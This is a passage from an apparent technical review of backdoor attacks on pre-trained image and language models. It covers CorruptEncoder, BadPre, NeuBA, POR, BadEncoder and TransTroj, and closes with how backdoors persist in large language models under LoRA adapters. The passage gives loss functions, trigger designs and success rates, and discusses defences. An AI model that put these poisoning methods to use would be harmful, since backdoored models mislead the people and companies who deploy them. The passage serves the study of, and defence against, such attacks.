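As a one-dimensional example, suppose the picture is a strip two units wide. The dog fills the left half, and a trigger 0.2 wide is in the middle of the right half. A crop 0.5 wide can start anywhere from 0 to 1.5. It shows only the dog if it starts between 0 and 0.5, which has a probability of 1/3, and the whole trigger without the dog if it starts between 1.1 and 1.4, which has a probability of 1/5. The probability that the first of two crops shows only the dog and the second shows the trigger without it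 is therefore 1/15, or about 7%. That is enough because the program makes new crops on every pass through the data. Many crops of a much wider strip would show neither the dog nor the trigger, while a narrower strip would put both in the same crop more often.

Zhang and colleagues compared CorruptEncoder with three other attacks, again poisoning 0.5% of about 127,000 ImageNet pictures. CTRL hides its trigger in the picture's frequencies, and PoisonedEncoder combines pictures in a simpler way. The table gives attack success rates in percent. The first task uses the same 100 classes as the pre-training data, and the second uses 100 different ones.

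| Downstream task | Saha and colleagues | CTRL | PoisonedEncoder | CorruptEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, same classes | 5.5 | 28.8 | 76.7 | 96.2 |
| ImageNet, other classes | 14.3 | 20.5 | 53.2 | 89.9 |
| Breeds of cat and dog | 4.6 | 35.4 | 45.8 | 72.1 |
| Flowers | 1.0 | 18.0 | 44.4 | 89.0 |

Unpoisoned models classified at most 1.5% of triggered pictures as the target class, so nearly all of CorruptEncoder's success comes from the backdoor. CorruptEncoder needed only three pictures of the target, while CTRL and the attack by Saha's team used 650. Accuracy on clean pictures stayed within about one point of an unpoisoned model's, and the attack worked with four contrastive methods.

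However, the three pictures came from the test set of the victim's task. An attacker who had to find them on the web might choose less suitable ones. CorruptEncoder ties the trigger to the objects in those pictures, so it fails if the user's classifier misclassifies them. The latent backdoor has the same weakness when the attacker's images of the target are unrepresentative. An extended version of CorruptEncoder adds poisoned pictures that pair the three objects with other examples of their class, to move the objects' embeddings closer to the centre of that class. This raised the success rate on the other ImageNet classes from 89.9% to 97.8%.

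The victims in these contrastive experiments never retrained the encoder. They used it as a zero-shot classifier or trained a linear layer on top, which is the most favourable case for the attacker. The high success rates therefore don't show that a contrastive backdoor would survive fine-tuning of the whole model. The latent backdoor worked almost perfectly on frozen layers but disappeared when the victim retrained earlier layers.

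### Changing the cropping or the pre-training task

CorruptEncoder depends on random cropping, so changing how images are cropped can prevent the backdoor. When Zhang and colleagues took both crops from nearly the same place in the image, the success rate fell from 89.9% to 0.9%, but clean accuracy also fell from 61.2% to 56.3%, because the model learns less from such similar views. Distillation with a clean fifth of the pre-training data reduced the success rate to 1.0% and left accuracy at 58.7%. Saha and colleagues also found that distillation removed their backdoor. In both studies, accuracy was much lower with less clean data.

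The person who pre-trains the model could also use a method that doesn't match views. Saha and colleagues tested two older methods, Jigsaw and RotNet. In Jigsaw, the model puts the shuffled pieces of a picture in order, and in RotNet, it works out how far a picture has been rotated. The poisoned models put only about 60 triggered pictures in the wrong class, compared with just under 50 for unpoisoned ones. But clean accuracy was about 20%, far below the 50% to 62% of models trained on matching views.

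Masked autoencoders, a more practical alternative, hide parts of a picture and learn to reconstruct them. The count rose from 13 to 82, a success rate of under 2%, and clean accuracy was about 64%. The low success rate could mean that the attack needs matching views. However, Saha and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model in this test because a linear classifier worked badly, and this might have erased the backdoor. They mention both explanations but did not test which was responsible.

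Recent work has focused on CLIP and similar models. *BadCLIP++* (2026) presents a backdoor meant to be stealthy and persistent, and *DSBA* (2026) presents a stealthy attack on self-supervised image models. Among the defences, *Assimilation Matters* (2025) checks the model itself for signs of a backdoor. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) is for users who can't inspect the model's weights. *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) relies on fine-tuning, and *GARD* (2026) uses gradients to guide the defence. According to the review *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), an earlier defence, CleanCLIP, is effective against attackers who don't adapt to it, and the related CleanerCLIP is more robust against those who do.

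### Masked language modelling

Masked autoencoders apply to pictures an idea that BERT had already used for text. During pre-training, BERT sees texts with some of the words hidden and learns to predict them from the rest. If M is the set of hidden positions, w_i the original word at position i, and x̃ the text with the gaps, the loss is

$$L_{MLM}=-\sum_{i\in M}\log P(w_i\mid\tilde{x})$$

To fill the gap in "The film was so ___ that I fell asleep", the model should give "boring" a high probability and "exciting" a low one. It can only do this by using the surrounding words. The embeddings it develops in doing so contain information about the meaning of the text, which makes them useful for classifying reviews later.

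In *BadPre*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021) inserted rare trigger fragments such as "cf" into Wikipedia passages and substituted random words for the ones BERT had to predict. They then trained an existing BERT model further on a mixture of clean and poisoned passages. They wanted the model to produce useless embeddings whenever the trigger was present, whatever the user's task.

The loss shows why random words have this effect. Suppose the attacker draws the replacement word w with probability q(w), without regard to the text. The average loss for a hidden word is then

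$$-\sum_{w} q(w)\log P(w\mid\tilde{x})$$

This is lowest when P equals q, so the model does best on triggered texts by making the same prediction every time, regardless of the rest of the text. The resulting embedding is useless to a classifier because it contains no information about the rest of the text.

Chen's team tested the attack on ten downstream tasks. The table gives results for six, with the trigger present in every input. The figures are accuracies, except in the last two rows, which use task-specific measures.

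| Downstream task | Unpoisoned BERT | BadPre |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 92.2 | 51.3 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI, three classes) | 83.9 | 33.0 |
| Does a passage answer a question? (QNLI) | 90.1 | 50.5 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 81.4 | 31.6 |
| Finding answers in a passage (SQuAD) | 75.0 | 60.9 |
| Finding names in a text | 88.0 | 40.9 |

In the first three rows, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. In the MRPC test, the F1 score for sentence pairs with the same meaning also fell from 87.3 to zero, so the classifier identified none of these pairs correctly. It had probably learned to answer "different" whenever the trigger was present. An attacker could exploit this consistent error but did not choose it, and another fine-tuning run might produce the opposite error.

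The paper reports a performance drop of "up to 100%". One of the 100% drops was on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, where the backdoored model's score fell to zero. A score of zero corresponds to guessing, although the paper describes it as worse than guessing. The trigger also lowers an unpoisoned model's score from 54.2 to 32.3, presumably because a stray "cf" makes a sentence ungrammatical, so the backdoor accounts for only part of the drop. On clean inputs, the backdoor usually lowered scores by less than 1%, but accuracy on RTE, a small task similar to MNLI, fell from 65.7% to 60.7%.

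Chen and colleagues also tried replacing the hidden words with their opposites, which had almost no effect, leaving accuracy on triggered film reviews at 92.3%. They suggest that words with opposite meanings often appear in the same contexts, so swapping them changes little. The loss also keeps the information that a classifier needs in the embedding, because to predict the opposite of "boring", the model must still infer from the text that "boring" belongs in the gap.

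BadPre needs a pre-training method that involves predicting words, so it can't be used in this form on a contrastively trained image encoder. It might work on models that learn to predict the next word, but the experiments covered only BERT. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) shows that other triggers can survive next-word pre-training, using a harmless one in the Gaperon-8B model.

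### Fixed output vectors

Two other attacks from 2021 leave the predicted words alone and control the model's output vector directly. For each trigger t, the attacker in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* chooses a vector v_t and trains the model to output it for every input with that trigger. The attack, called NeuBA, minimises

$$L=L_{PT}+\sum_t D\big(f(x\oplus t),\,v_t\big)$$

L_PT is the ordinary pre-training loss on clean data, x ⊕ t is the input x with the trigger t, and D measures the difference between two vectors.

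*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* describes a similar attack, POR, short for "predefined output representation". Instead of repeating the original pre-training task, the attacker keeps a frozen copy of the clean model as a reference. Let T_i be the poisoned model's output for position i and T′_i the reference model's. Position 0 is the special marker whose vector the user's classifier will read. The losses for clean and triggered texts are

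$$L_{\text{clean}}=\sum_{i\ge 0}\mathrm{MSE}(T_i,T'_i),\qquad L_{\text{trigger}}=\mathrm{MSE}(T_0,v)+\sum_{i\ge 1}\mathrm{MSE}(T_i,T'_i)$$

MSE is the mean squared error. The poisoned model must match the clean one everywhere except in the marker's vector for triggered texts. The attacker can train it on general text without labels.

If fine-tuning changes the model little, the user's classifier will receive nearly the same vector for every triggered text and give all of these texts the same label. The attacker cannot choose that label in advance, as RIPPLe's attacker does, and must wait to see which label it is.

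### Which label does a fixed vector receive?

Take a classifier with two classes that calls a text positive when w·h + b is above zero, where h is the text's embedding. The weights w start at random values w₀. If the user trains only this layer by gradient descent, each step adds multiples of the training texts' embeddings h_i to the weights. The final score for the attacker's vector v is therefore

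$$w\cdot v+b=w_0\cdot v+\sum_i c_i\,(h_i\cdot v)+b$$

The numbers c_i depend on training. If v is perpendicular to all the clean embeddings, every product h_i·v is zero, so the sum is zero. Apart from b, the score then depends only on the random starting weights.

Suppose positive reviews have the embedding (1, 0), negative reviews have (−1, 0), and the attacker chose v = (0, 1) as the trigger's embedding. The classifier's weights start at (0.02, 0.03) in one run and (0.02, −0.04) in another. In both runs, training raises the first weight to 3 and leaves the second unchanged, and the bias b stays at zero. Both classifiers label every clean review correctly. But v scores 0.03 in the first run and −0.04 in the second, so the trigger's label changes from positive to negative. In practice, the vectors aren't exactly perpendicular, and fine-tuning also changes the encoder. Still, in the NeuBA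 experiments, the triggers' labels changed from run to run when the same poisoned model was fine-tuned with different random starting values.

An attacker can improve the odds by planting several triggers with different vectors. If b is small, v and −v receive opposite labels, so two triggers can cover both classes. POR extends this to more classes by using eight vectors, each made of three blocks, with each block filled with either 1s or −1s. The table shows how many of a task's classes the eight triggers together reached, averaged over ten runs. The last column gives the expected share of classes reached if each trigger landed on a random class, which is 1 − (1 − 1/C)⁸ for C classes.

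| Downstream task | Classes | Reached by the triggers | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 4 | 95% | 90% |
| Subjects | 4 | 90% | 90% |
| YouTube | 9 | 67.8% | 61% |

With 16 triggers, coverage of the nine YouTube classes rose to 82%, compared with the 85% expected if triggers were assigned to classes at random. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* interprets the results as evidence that spreading the vectors evenly reaches more classes. The eight vectors did work better than a set of nine in which neighbouring vectors were similar, which covered only 45.6% of the YouTube classes, but the coverage is still close to chance. With the eight vectors, an attacker who wanted one particular YouTube class would have no trigger for it about a third of the time, and would have to query the finished classifier to find out.

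### How well do fixed vectors work?

NeuBA's success rate depends on whether one takes the best trigger for each label or averages over all triggers. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* reports 92% to 100% for BERT on film reviews, toxic posts and spam, using the best of six triggers for each label and apparently averaging over five fine-tuning runs. The POR team retested the poisoned model that the NeuBA team had uploaded to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and averaged over all six triggers. NeuBA succeeded 31.0% of the time, compared with 78.3% for POR with the same triggers. One NeuBA trigger succeeded 98.7% of the time, but the other five stayed below 30%. The two sets of figures are compatible, because an attacker who can query the finished classifier needs only one good trigger for the label they want.

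The POR paper also tested RIPPLES, poisoned for film reviews, on other tasks and measured how many copies of the trigger it took to change a label. In SST-2 film reviews, RIPPLES and POR both needed one. In tweets, where the task was to detect abusive language, RIPPLES needed 6.3 on average and POR 1.1. A tweet in this dataset has about 37 words, so six copies of a nonsense fragment would be conspicuous. Both attacks had difficulty with spam detection in Enron emails, where RIPPLES needed 9.3 copies and POR 5.0. RIPPLES thus lost much of its strength outside the task it was prepared for, and POR lost less because it was not prepared for a particular task.

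Both attacks depend on the user's classifier using the vector that the attacker controls, not on masked words. POR also worked on XLNet and BART, whose pre-training differs from BERT's, and NeuBA had a 100% success rate on two image models, VGGNet and ViT. In BERT, a small layer called the pooler produces the vector that the classifier uses. In the NeuBA experiments, giving the pooler new random weights before fine-tuning reduced the success rate on film reviews from 100% to 58.0% for "positive" and from 93.0% to 7.2% for "negative", while clean accuracy stayed at 93.2%. Resetting the last layer of VGGNet in the same way had no effect on most of the image tasks.

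The model's design can also limit the attacker's choice of label. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales activations with statistics from the training data. In a VGGNet with batch normalisation, all six NeuBA triggers led to the same class in two of three tasks, so the attacker could not trigger the other class. Like RIPPLe, NeuBA worked best with rare triggers. When the trigger words appeared in the user's fine-tuning data, its average success rate on Enron emails was below 20%.

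Later attackers have tried to choose the output vectors less arbitrarily. According to *Patronus* (2025), a paper on defending against such backdoors, the UOR attack uses contrastive learning to find suitable vectors automatically.

Masked-word prediction is now also used in masked diffusion language models, which write text by filling in many gaps at once and are also vulnerable to backdoors. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) presents a defence called UNMASK, which scores each word in the input for how specifically and how strongly it affects the output. In tests with two attacks and four models, it detected 99.3% of inputs with a trigger while raising a false alarm for 5% of clean ones. The best older method adapted for comparison detected 54.8%. UNMASK can also remove the backdoor from the model, which reduced the average attack success rate from 95% to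 1%.

### Do these attacks need to know the task?

The BadPre paper calls its attack "task-agnostic", and the NeuBA paper calls its own "universal", but at least one 2025 paper classifies BadPre as task-specific. The disagreement is partly about what "task-agnostic" covers. The term fairly describes how BadPre's attacker plants the backdoor, because the attacker needs no data or labels from the downstream task, and the same method of poisoning BERT disrupted all ten tasks in the tests. But the attack is built around one pre-training method, and the attacker can't choose which error the trigger causes. An attacker could use BadPre to make a spam filter unreliable without knowing anything about the filter, but couldn't ensure that the trigger makes the filter classify their own spam as legitimate.

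## How much must the attacker know about the downstream task?

An attacker who wants a trigger to produce a particular label has to know that the victim's classifier will have that label. This is true even of some attacks whose inventors call them task-agnostic. The attacks differ more in what else the attacker has to get right, such as which layers the victim will retrain.

The table compares the attacks on five points. "Needed" means the attack usually fails if the attacker gets the point wrong, and "helpful" means it becomes weaker or less predictable. The last three rows are attacks on image models, from *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021), *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which presents the TransTroj attack, and *Poison-then-Hide*.

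| Attack | Target class among the labels | Task data | Frozen layers | Training settings | Pre-training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIPPLES, layerwise poisoning, embedding poisoning, TrojanLM | Needed | Needed (a proxy can do) | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Model-reuse attack | Needed | Needed (one target image) | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Latent backdoor | Needed | Needed (a proxy can do) | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
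| Poisoned captions | Needed | Not needed | Untested | Not needed | Needed |
| CorruptEncoder | Needed | Needed (target images only) | Untested | Not needed | Needed |
| BadPre | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| NeuBA, POR | Helpful | Not needed | Helpful | Not needed | Not needed |
| BadEncoder | Needed | Needed (target images only) | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
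| TransTroj | Needed | Needed (target images only) | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Poison-then-Hide | Needed | Needed (a proxy can do) | Not needed | Helpful | Not needed |

Only BadPre, NeuBA and POR work without a known target class. Two cells in the table are marked "untested" because the victims in those experiments never retrained the encoder.

### What does a wrong guess cost?

If the victim's classifier lacks the target class, the attacker can't control which label the trigger produces. NeuBA and POR don't depend on a single target class, but knowing the number of classes still helps the attacker decide how many triggers to plant.

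An experiment in *Poison-then-Hide* shows that knowing the labels isn't always enough. The attacker simulates fine-tuning by several victims and designs a faint trigger that works on the resulting models. The attacker then trains the encoder on the task and the backdoor together, and suppresses the encoder's response to the trigger before release. The victim's fine-tuning reactivates the backdoor. When attacker and victim both used photographs of house numbers, the trigger flipped 45% of labels to the digit 2. When the victim fine-tuned on handwritten digits instead, the rate was 0.04%, although the labels were the same ten digits and clean accuracy was 99.4%.

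A smaller difference between the datasets weakened the attack less. In another test, attacker and victim used different collections of aerial photographs, and the target class was "parking lot". The flip rate was 87% with a ResNet-50 network, 49% with CLIP and 40% with DINOv2, another large image model. A proxy dataset therefore has to resemble the victim's in appearance as well as labels, but there is no clear point at which it becomes too different.

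Having the victim's exact data can also make this attack fail for the attacker. The flip rate was 99.6% when none of the 919 images that the attacker had poisoned appeared in the victim's data, but zero when the victim trained on clean, correctly labeled copies of all of them. The trigger is so faint that the clean copies look almost the same as the poisoned images, so they probably teach the model to ignore it. Kurita and colleagues treated full data knowledge as the best case for the attacker, which was reasonable for RIPPLe's conspicuous trigger words but doesn't hold for every attack.

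In Yao and colleagues' face recognition test, a wrong guess about the frozen layers reduced the latent backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0%. *Poison-then-Hide* provides separate evidence, although it comes from a team with a competing attack. After full fine-tuning on aerial photographs in 45 classes, the latent backdoor succeeded 2.3% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. On tissue images labelled "tumour" or "no tumour", it succeeded 57% of the time, but this included images that the classifier would have labelled "no tumour" anyway. The flip rate, which excludes those images, was only 1.9%.

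The victim's training settings affect many of these backdoors, but knowing them rarely helps the attacker. A higher learning rate weakened RIPPLES even when the attacker had prepared for it. Poison-then-Hide is a partial exception because its attacker simulates the victim's training. In the house-number test, shortening the simulated runs cut the attack's success rate from 51% to 26%. Simulating with the wrong optimiser or training only some of the weights did not clearly weaken the attack, but this result comes from a single run.

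Only attackers who add examples to someone else's training data have to guess the pre-training method. Attackers who alter a finished model can usually find out how it was trained. For BadPre, "needed" in the last column means that the attacker can use only certain models. The victim can't disrupt the attack by choosing a different pre-training method.

### BadEncoder: matching a reference image

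Jia and colleagues wanted to attack encoders that had learned from unlabelled pictures. The attacker chooses a downstream task and a target class, and finds at least one picture of that class, called a reference image, on the internet. The attacker also needs a collection of unlabelled pictures, which can be about anything. Let f be the clean encoder, f′ the poisoned one, x an unlabelled picture, t the trigger and r a reference image. The attacker trains f′ to minimise

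$$L=-\mathbb{E}\big[s(f'(x\oplus t),f'(r))\big]-\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}\big[s(f'(r),f(r))\big]-\lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s(f'(x),f(x))\big]$$

where s is the cosine similarity of two embeddings and 𝔼 stands for the average over the attacker's pictures. The first term gives triggered pictures the same embedding as the reference image. The second keeps the reference image's own embedding where it was, so that the victim's classifier will still recognise it, and the third does the same for all other clean pictures.

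This loss is close to the latent backdoor's, but the attacker doesn't need labelled pictures of other classes or a temporary classifier. In a test with ten classes of everyday objects, the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time with all three terms, 59% without the second, and about 9% without either the first or the third, which is no better than chance.

The attack succeeded at least 95% of the time in six combinations of pre-training data and downstream task. When the task was classifying house numbers, images with the same white square were classified as the target digit 38% to 46% of the time even with an unpoisoned encoder, because that digit was the most common one. The attack also worked when the unlabelled collection consisted of food photographs, with success rates of 85% to 98%. In all these tests, the victim left the encoder frozen and trained only a small classifier on top.

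The choice of reference image can decide whether the attack works. Jia and colleagues tried three pictures of trucks, which gave success rates of 99.7%, 11.6% and 0.2%. The victim's classifier labelled only the first as a truck, and it gave triggered images the same label as their reference image. An attacker can't check in advance how the classifier will label a picture, but using all three together gave a success rate of 99.2%. An attacker can also prepare for several tasks by giving one encoder a separate trigger for each. An encoder with triggers for traffic signs, house numbers and everyday objects reached at least 93% on each task.

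Jia and colleagues also ran the latent backdoor on their encoders, where it succeeded between 0.2% and 24% of the time. They attribute these low rates to the attack poisoning a classifier built on the encoder instead of optimising the encoder directly. But they gave the attack only one picture of the target, and Yao and colleagues had already found that one picture was unreliable. The comparison shows that BadEncoder needs fewer pictures, but not how the two attacks would compare if both had many.

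### TransTroj's two stages

Wang and colleagues designed TransTroj for victims who fine-tune the whole model. They argue that fine-tuning easily erases a backdoor with an arbitrary trigger, such as a white square, because nothing in the victim's data resembles the trigger. If the model already represented the trigger similarly to the target class, training on the victim's own pictures of that class would help maintain the backdoor.

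The attacker collects about ten reference images and averages their embeddings in the clean model F. In the first stage, the attacker leaves the model alone and adjusts the trigger, a faint pattern spread over the whole image, to minimise

$$L_{\text{pre}}=-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}s\big(F(x\oplus t),\bar r\big),\qquad \lVert t\rVert_\infty\le\xi$$

Here r̄ is the average reference embedding and D the attacker's collection of unlabelled pictures. The condition on the right limits how much the trigger can change any pixel. In the second stage, the attacker keeps the trigger fixed and trains the poisoned model F̃ to minimise

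$$L=-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}s\big(\tilde F(x\oplus t),\bar r\big)-\frac{\lambda}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}s\big(\tilde F(x),F(x)\big)$$

The first sum moves the embeddings of triggered images further towards r̄, and the second keeps the embeddings of clean images in place. The published formulas for this stage lack the minus signs and would push the embeddings apart as written, so the omission must be a mistake.

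Suppose r̄ is (1, 0) and a picture's embedding is (0, 1), so their similarity is zero. The first stage finds a trigger that moves the embedding to (0.8, 0.6), a similarity of 0.8, and the second stage raises the similarity to 0.99 by changing the model's weights. If fine-tuning completely undid the second stage, the similarity would fall back to 0.8. If the trigger were instead a white square that the clean model ignores, it would fall back to zero. Wang and colleagues claim that fine-tuning does not alter the similarity gained in the first stage. That can't be strictly true, because the similarity depends on weights that the victim changes.

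### Twenty epochs of full fine-tuning

To test this, Wang and colleagues trained all the weights of each poisoned model for 20 epochs, or passes through the victim's data. They compared TransTroj with BadEncoder and NeuBA on six tasks. These are the attack success rates, in percent, for general objects (CIFAR-10) and for breeds of cat and dog:

| Model and task | BadEncoder | NeuBA | TransTroj |
|---|---|---|---|
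| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 9.8 | 13.7 | 100 |
| ResNet-18, pets | 81.3 | 4.5 | 99.7 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 9.6 | 57.2 | 99.5 |
| VGG-11, pets | 75.1 | 60.5 | 99.1 |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 82.0 | 100 |
| ViT-B/16, pets | 0.1 | 65.0 | 100 |

TransTroj's attack success rate was at least 91.5% in all 18 combinations of model and task, and it usually changed clean accuracy by less than a percentage point. BadEncoder's success rate was below 10% in 13 of the 18. A tenth of CIFAR-10's test images already belong to the target class, so if the test included those images, a success rate of 9.8% on CIFAR-10 means the backdoor no longer had a measurable effect.

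The 0.1% with ViT is stranger, because even a harmless trigger would have scored about 10%. The trigger may still have moved every image to a single wrong class, as happened with the badly chosen truck images.

BadEncoder's results on pets show that full fine-tuning doesn't always erase the backdoor. The pet dataset is small, so 20 epochs amount to far fewer updates than on CIFAR-10. This can't be the whole reason the backdoor survived, since BadEncoder's attack success rate with ResNet-18 was only 1.0% on another small dataset, Caltech 101.

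The comparison with NeuBA is less reliable. Wang and colleagues had to extend NeuBA to tasks with more than two classes, and the unpoisoned models they compare it with are much less accurate than those they use for the other attacks (60.4% versus 88.1% on pets with ResNet-18). Either the starting weights or the fine-tuning must have differed.

It is also unclear how much of TransTroj's success comes from the poisoned weights. Other triggers did far worse in the same procedure. When a patch replaced the optimised trigger, a backdoor for "sunflower" succeeded 69% of the time on one task and at most 11% on two others, compared with at least 98.7% for the optimised trigger. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the optimised trigger works on a classifier fine-tuned from the clean model. The same test on ADBA, the distillation attack, showed that its trigger worked almost as well without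 a backdoor. Wang and colleagues also used only one learning rate for each model, although a higher rate weakened RIPPLES the most.

A victim can weaken the backdoor by discarding some of the pre-trained weights before fine-tuning, but this can also make the model less accurate. When Wang and colleagues reset the last four convolutional layers of ResNet-18, TransTroj's success rate on pets fell to 33%, and accuracy fell from 88% to 79%.

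In their overview of earlier attacks, Wang and colleagues also mark RIPPLe and the latent backdoor as "not durable", but they ran neither attack. The label fits the latent backdoor under full fine-tuning, as experiments by Yao and colleagues and in *Poison-then-Hide* show. It is misleading for RIPPLe, whose backdoor often survived full fine-tuning at the usual learning rate.

### Is "task-agnostic" a useful category?

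Wang and colleagues call TransTroj task-agnostic because it works in any downstream task that contains the target class. A backdoor for "sunflower" succeeded at least 98.7% of the time in three tasks that all included sunflowers. The latent backdoor also works in any task that contains its target, provided the victim freezes the right layers, but Wang and colleagues classify it as task-specific because it needs labelled data similar to the victim's. The two attacks differ in how much data they need and whether they survive retraining, but neither works as intended if the downstream task lacks the class the attacker chose.

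The BadPre and NeuBA papers use a different standard, which is whether the attacker can plant the backdoor without knowing the task. NeuBA meets this standard better than TransTroj does. Wang and colleagues rate NeuBA only "partially" task-agnostic because its fixed vectors may not map to the class the attacker wants. They group BadPre with the task-specific attacks because it relies on masked language modelling.

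Papers also disagree on how to classify attacks that use proxy data. The survey by Cheng and colleagues lists domain shift as a kind of task-agnostic attack, but it classifies RIPPLe and layerwise poisoning as task-specific, even though their inventors tested them under domain shift. *SynGhost* by Cheng, Du and colleagues (2024), which has the same first author, separates domain-shifting attacks from task-agnostic ones and classifies RIPPLe as domain-shifting. It says these attacks grow weaker as the gap between the proxy and downstream datasets widens. *Poison-then-Hide* introduces another term, "task-conditioned", for an attacker who can anticipate the type of task and the target class well enough to collect a small dataset.

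There is still a case for keeping the division. An attacker who must predict the task and its labels poses little threat to a company whose task is unusual and whose labels are private, but BadPre could still disrupt that company's classifier. The two kinds of attack can also behave differently in a finished classifier. For example, the defence STRIP looks for unusually confident predictions, but it failed against POR in *SynGhost* because texts with POR's trigger produced unusually uncertain ones. Cheng, Du and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's inability to choose a label. A filter that looked for uncertainty instead reduced POR's success rate on toxic posts from 100% to 10%.

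How much the attacker must know can be treated as a matter of degree, because an attack prepared for one task can still work on another. RIPPLES, prepared for film reviews, still worked on abusive tweets with enough copies of the trigger. Poison-then-Hide transferred between two collections of aerial photographs but failed between two kinds of digit. An attacker can also need very little of one kind of knowledge and a lot of another. BadEncoder needs only a single picture, but it usually fails if the victim retrains the encoder.

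The evidence supports one firm distinction between attackers who choose the label before they release the model and those who discover it afterwards. In BadPre, NeuBA and POR, the attacker discovers the label afterwards, and these attacks can reasonably be called task-agnostic. BadEncoder and TransTroj are better described as class-specific, because they can work across many tasks but only on those that include the chosen class.

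## Do such attacks work on large language models?

Attackers can plant lasting backdoors in large language models, and the way people use these models sometimes makes this easier. Many users train only a small add-on and leave the downloaded weights unchanged, so a backdoor in those weights remains. An attacker who wants the model to write gibberish or reveal its instructions also doesn't need to guess a label. However, most of the evidence comes from models with at most 13 billion parameters. When researchers used pre-training text to plant a backdoor that makes the model answer harmful requests, it did not measurably survive chatbot training.

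### What is different about a large language model?

Fine-tuning all the weights of a model with billions of parameters takes a lot of memory. Many users therefore choose LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes as a prevalent way to adapt such models. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product the model adds to it:

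$$W' = W + BA$$

Suppose W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows. The user then trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4%. This kind of add-on is called an adapter. Prompt-tuning changes even less of the model. It keeps every weight fixed and trains only a few vectors that the model processes along with the input.

The output is also different, because a language model produces text instead of a label. In the definition given by *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), a function g adds the trigger t to a prompt x, and the attacker trains the model on pairs (g(x, t), y\*), where y\* is any response the attacker wants. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller, 2024) lists responses with a changed sentiment, refusals of legitimate questions, false content and nonsense. Any language model can refuse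 a question or write nonsense, so an attacker who wants these behaviours doesn't have to know which classes the user will have.

Finally, one model serves many tasks. Users may describe a task in words (zero-shot use), add a few worked examples to the prompt (few-shot use), or fine-tune the model several times for different purposes. An attacker who trains the model on one poisoned task can damage its performance on the others. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured this damage on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Before ordinary training on poisoned film reviews, the model gave exactly correct answers to 44.5% of the questions in an unrelated test. Afterwards, it gave them to 31.6%.

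### Poisoned weights under adapters

In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024), Zhao, Gan and colleagues tested how well backdoors survive when the victim trains only an adapter. They used three triggers: the fragment "mn", the sentence "I watched this 3D movie", and a particular sentence structure. Each backdoor worked more than 95% of the time before the victim's training. The table shows the attack success rates after it, in percent, for LLaMA-7B on film reviews (SST-2), with IMDb as the attacker's proxy dataset. P-tuning v1 is a variant of prompt-tuning.

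| Trigger | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prompt-tuning | P-tuning v1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "mn" | 33.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fixed sentence | 14.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sentence structure | 47.2 | 70.9 | 95.1 | 87.0 |

The first two backdoors lost no effectiveness with LoRA. Clean accuracy was about 96% with LoRA and between 92% and 95% with full fine-tuning, so a user would have no accuracy-related reason to avoid LoRA.

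A comparison of two adapter methods suggests that training more weights makes the attacks less successful. With RoBERTa, a model related to BERT, the three attacks succeeded 90% of the time on average after P-tuning v1 and 59% after P-tuning v2, which trains more weights. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to catastrophic forgetting.

Full fine-tuning did not reliably remove the backdoors, though. When the attacker had the victim's own film reviews, the fixed-sentence backdoor still worked 99.7% of the time in the fully fine-tuned LLaMA model, and the sentence-structure backdoor 92.3%. On customer reviews, all three backdoors still worked more than 90% of the time after full fine-tuning, even though the attacker had only film reviews as a proxy. In these cases, the attacks were only slightly more successful with an adapter.

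The results on CoLA, which tests whether sentences are grammatical, are harder to interpret. Two of the triggers worked every time in the fully fine-tuned LLaMA model, but the target was label 0, which in CoLA normally means "ungrammatical". A sentence with a stray "mn" is ungrammatical, so a classifier without a backdoor should often give the same answer. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often an unpoisoned model does so. They also tested only classification, so their results don't show whether a backdoor that produces longer text would survive as well.

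### Why do adapters leave the backdoor in place?

The latent backdoor worked only if the victim froze the layers that carried it, and Yao and colleagues had the attacker recommend this in the model's instructions. People who fine-tune with adapters already freeze the original weights to save memory. Training only a new classification layer on top of the frozen model meets the condition exactly.

With LoRA or prompt-tuning, the condition holds only approximately. The original weights don't change, but the trained vectors alter what the layers receive, and the product BA alters what they compute. Suppose a trigger adds the vector u to the input of a layer. The layer's response to the trigger changes from Wu to

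$$W'u = Wu + B(Au)$$

Even the smallest adapter, in which B is a single column and A a single row, could cancel this response completely. If B = −Wu and A = uᵀ/‖u‖², then Au = 1 and Wu + BAu = 0. However, training on the victim's clean data doesn't steer the adapter towards these values. Full fine-tuning on that data isn't steered towards cancelling the response either, but it changes far more weights, so it is more likely to disturb the backdoor by accident.

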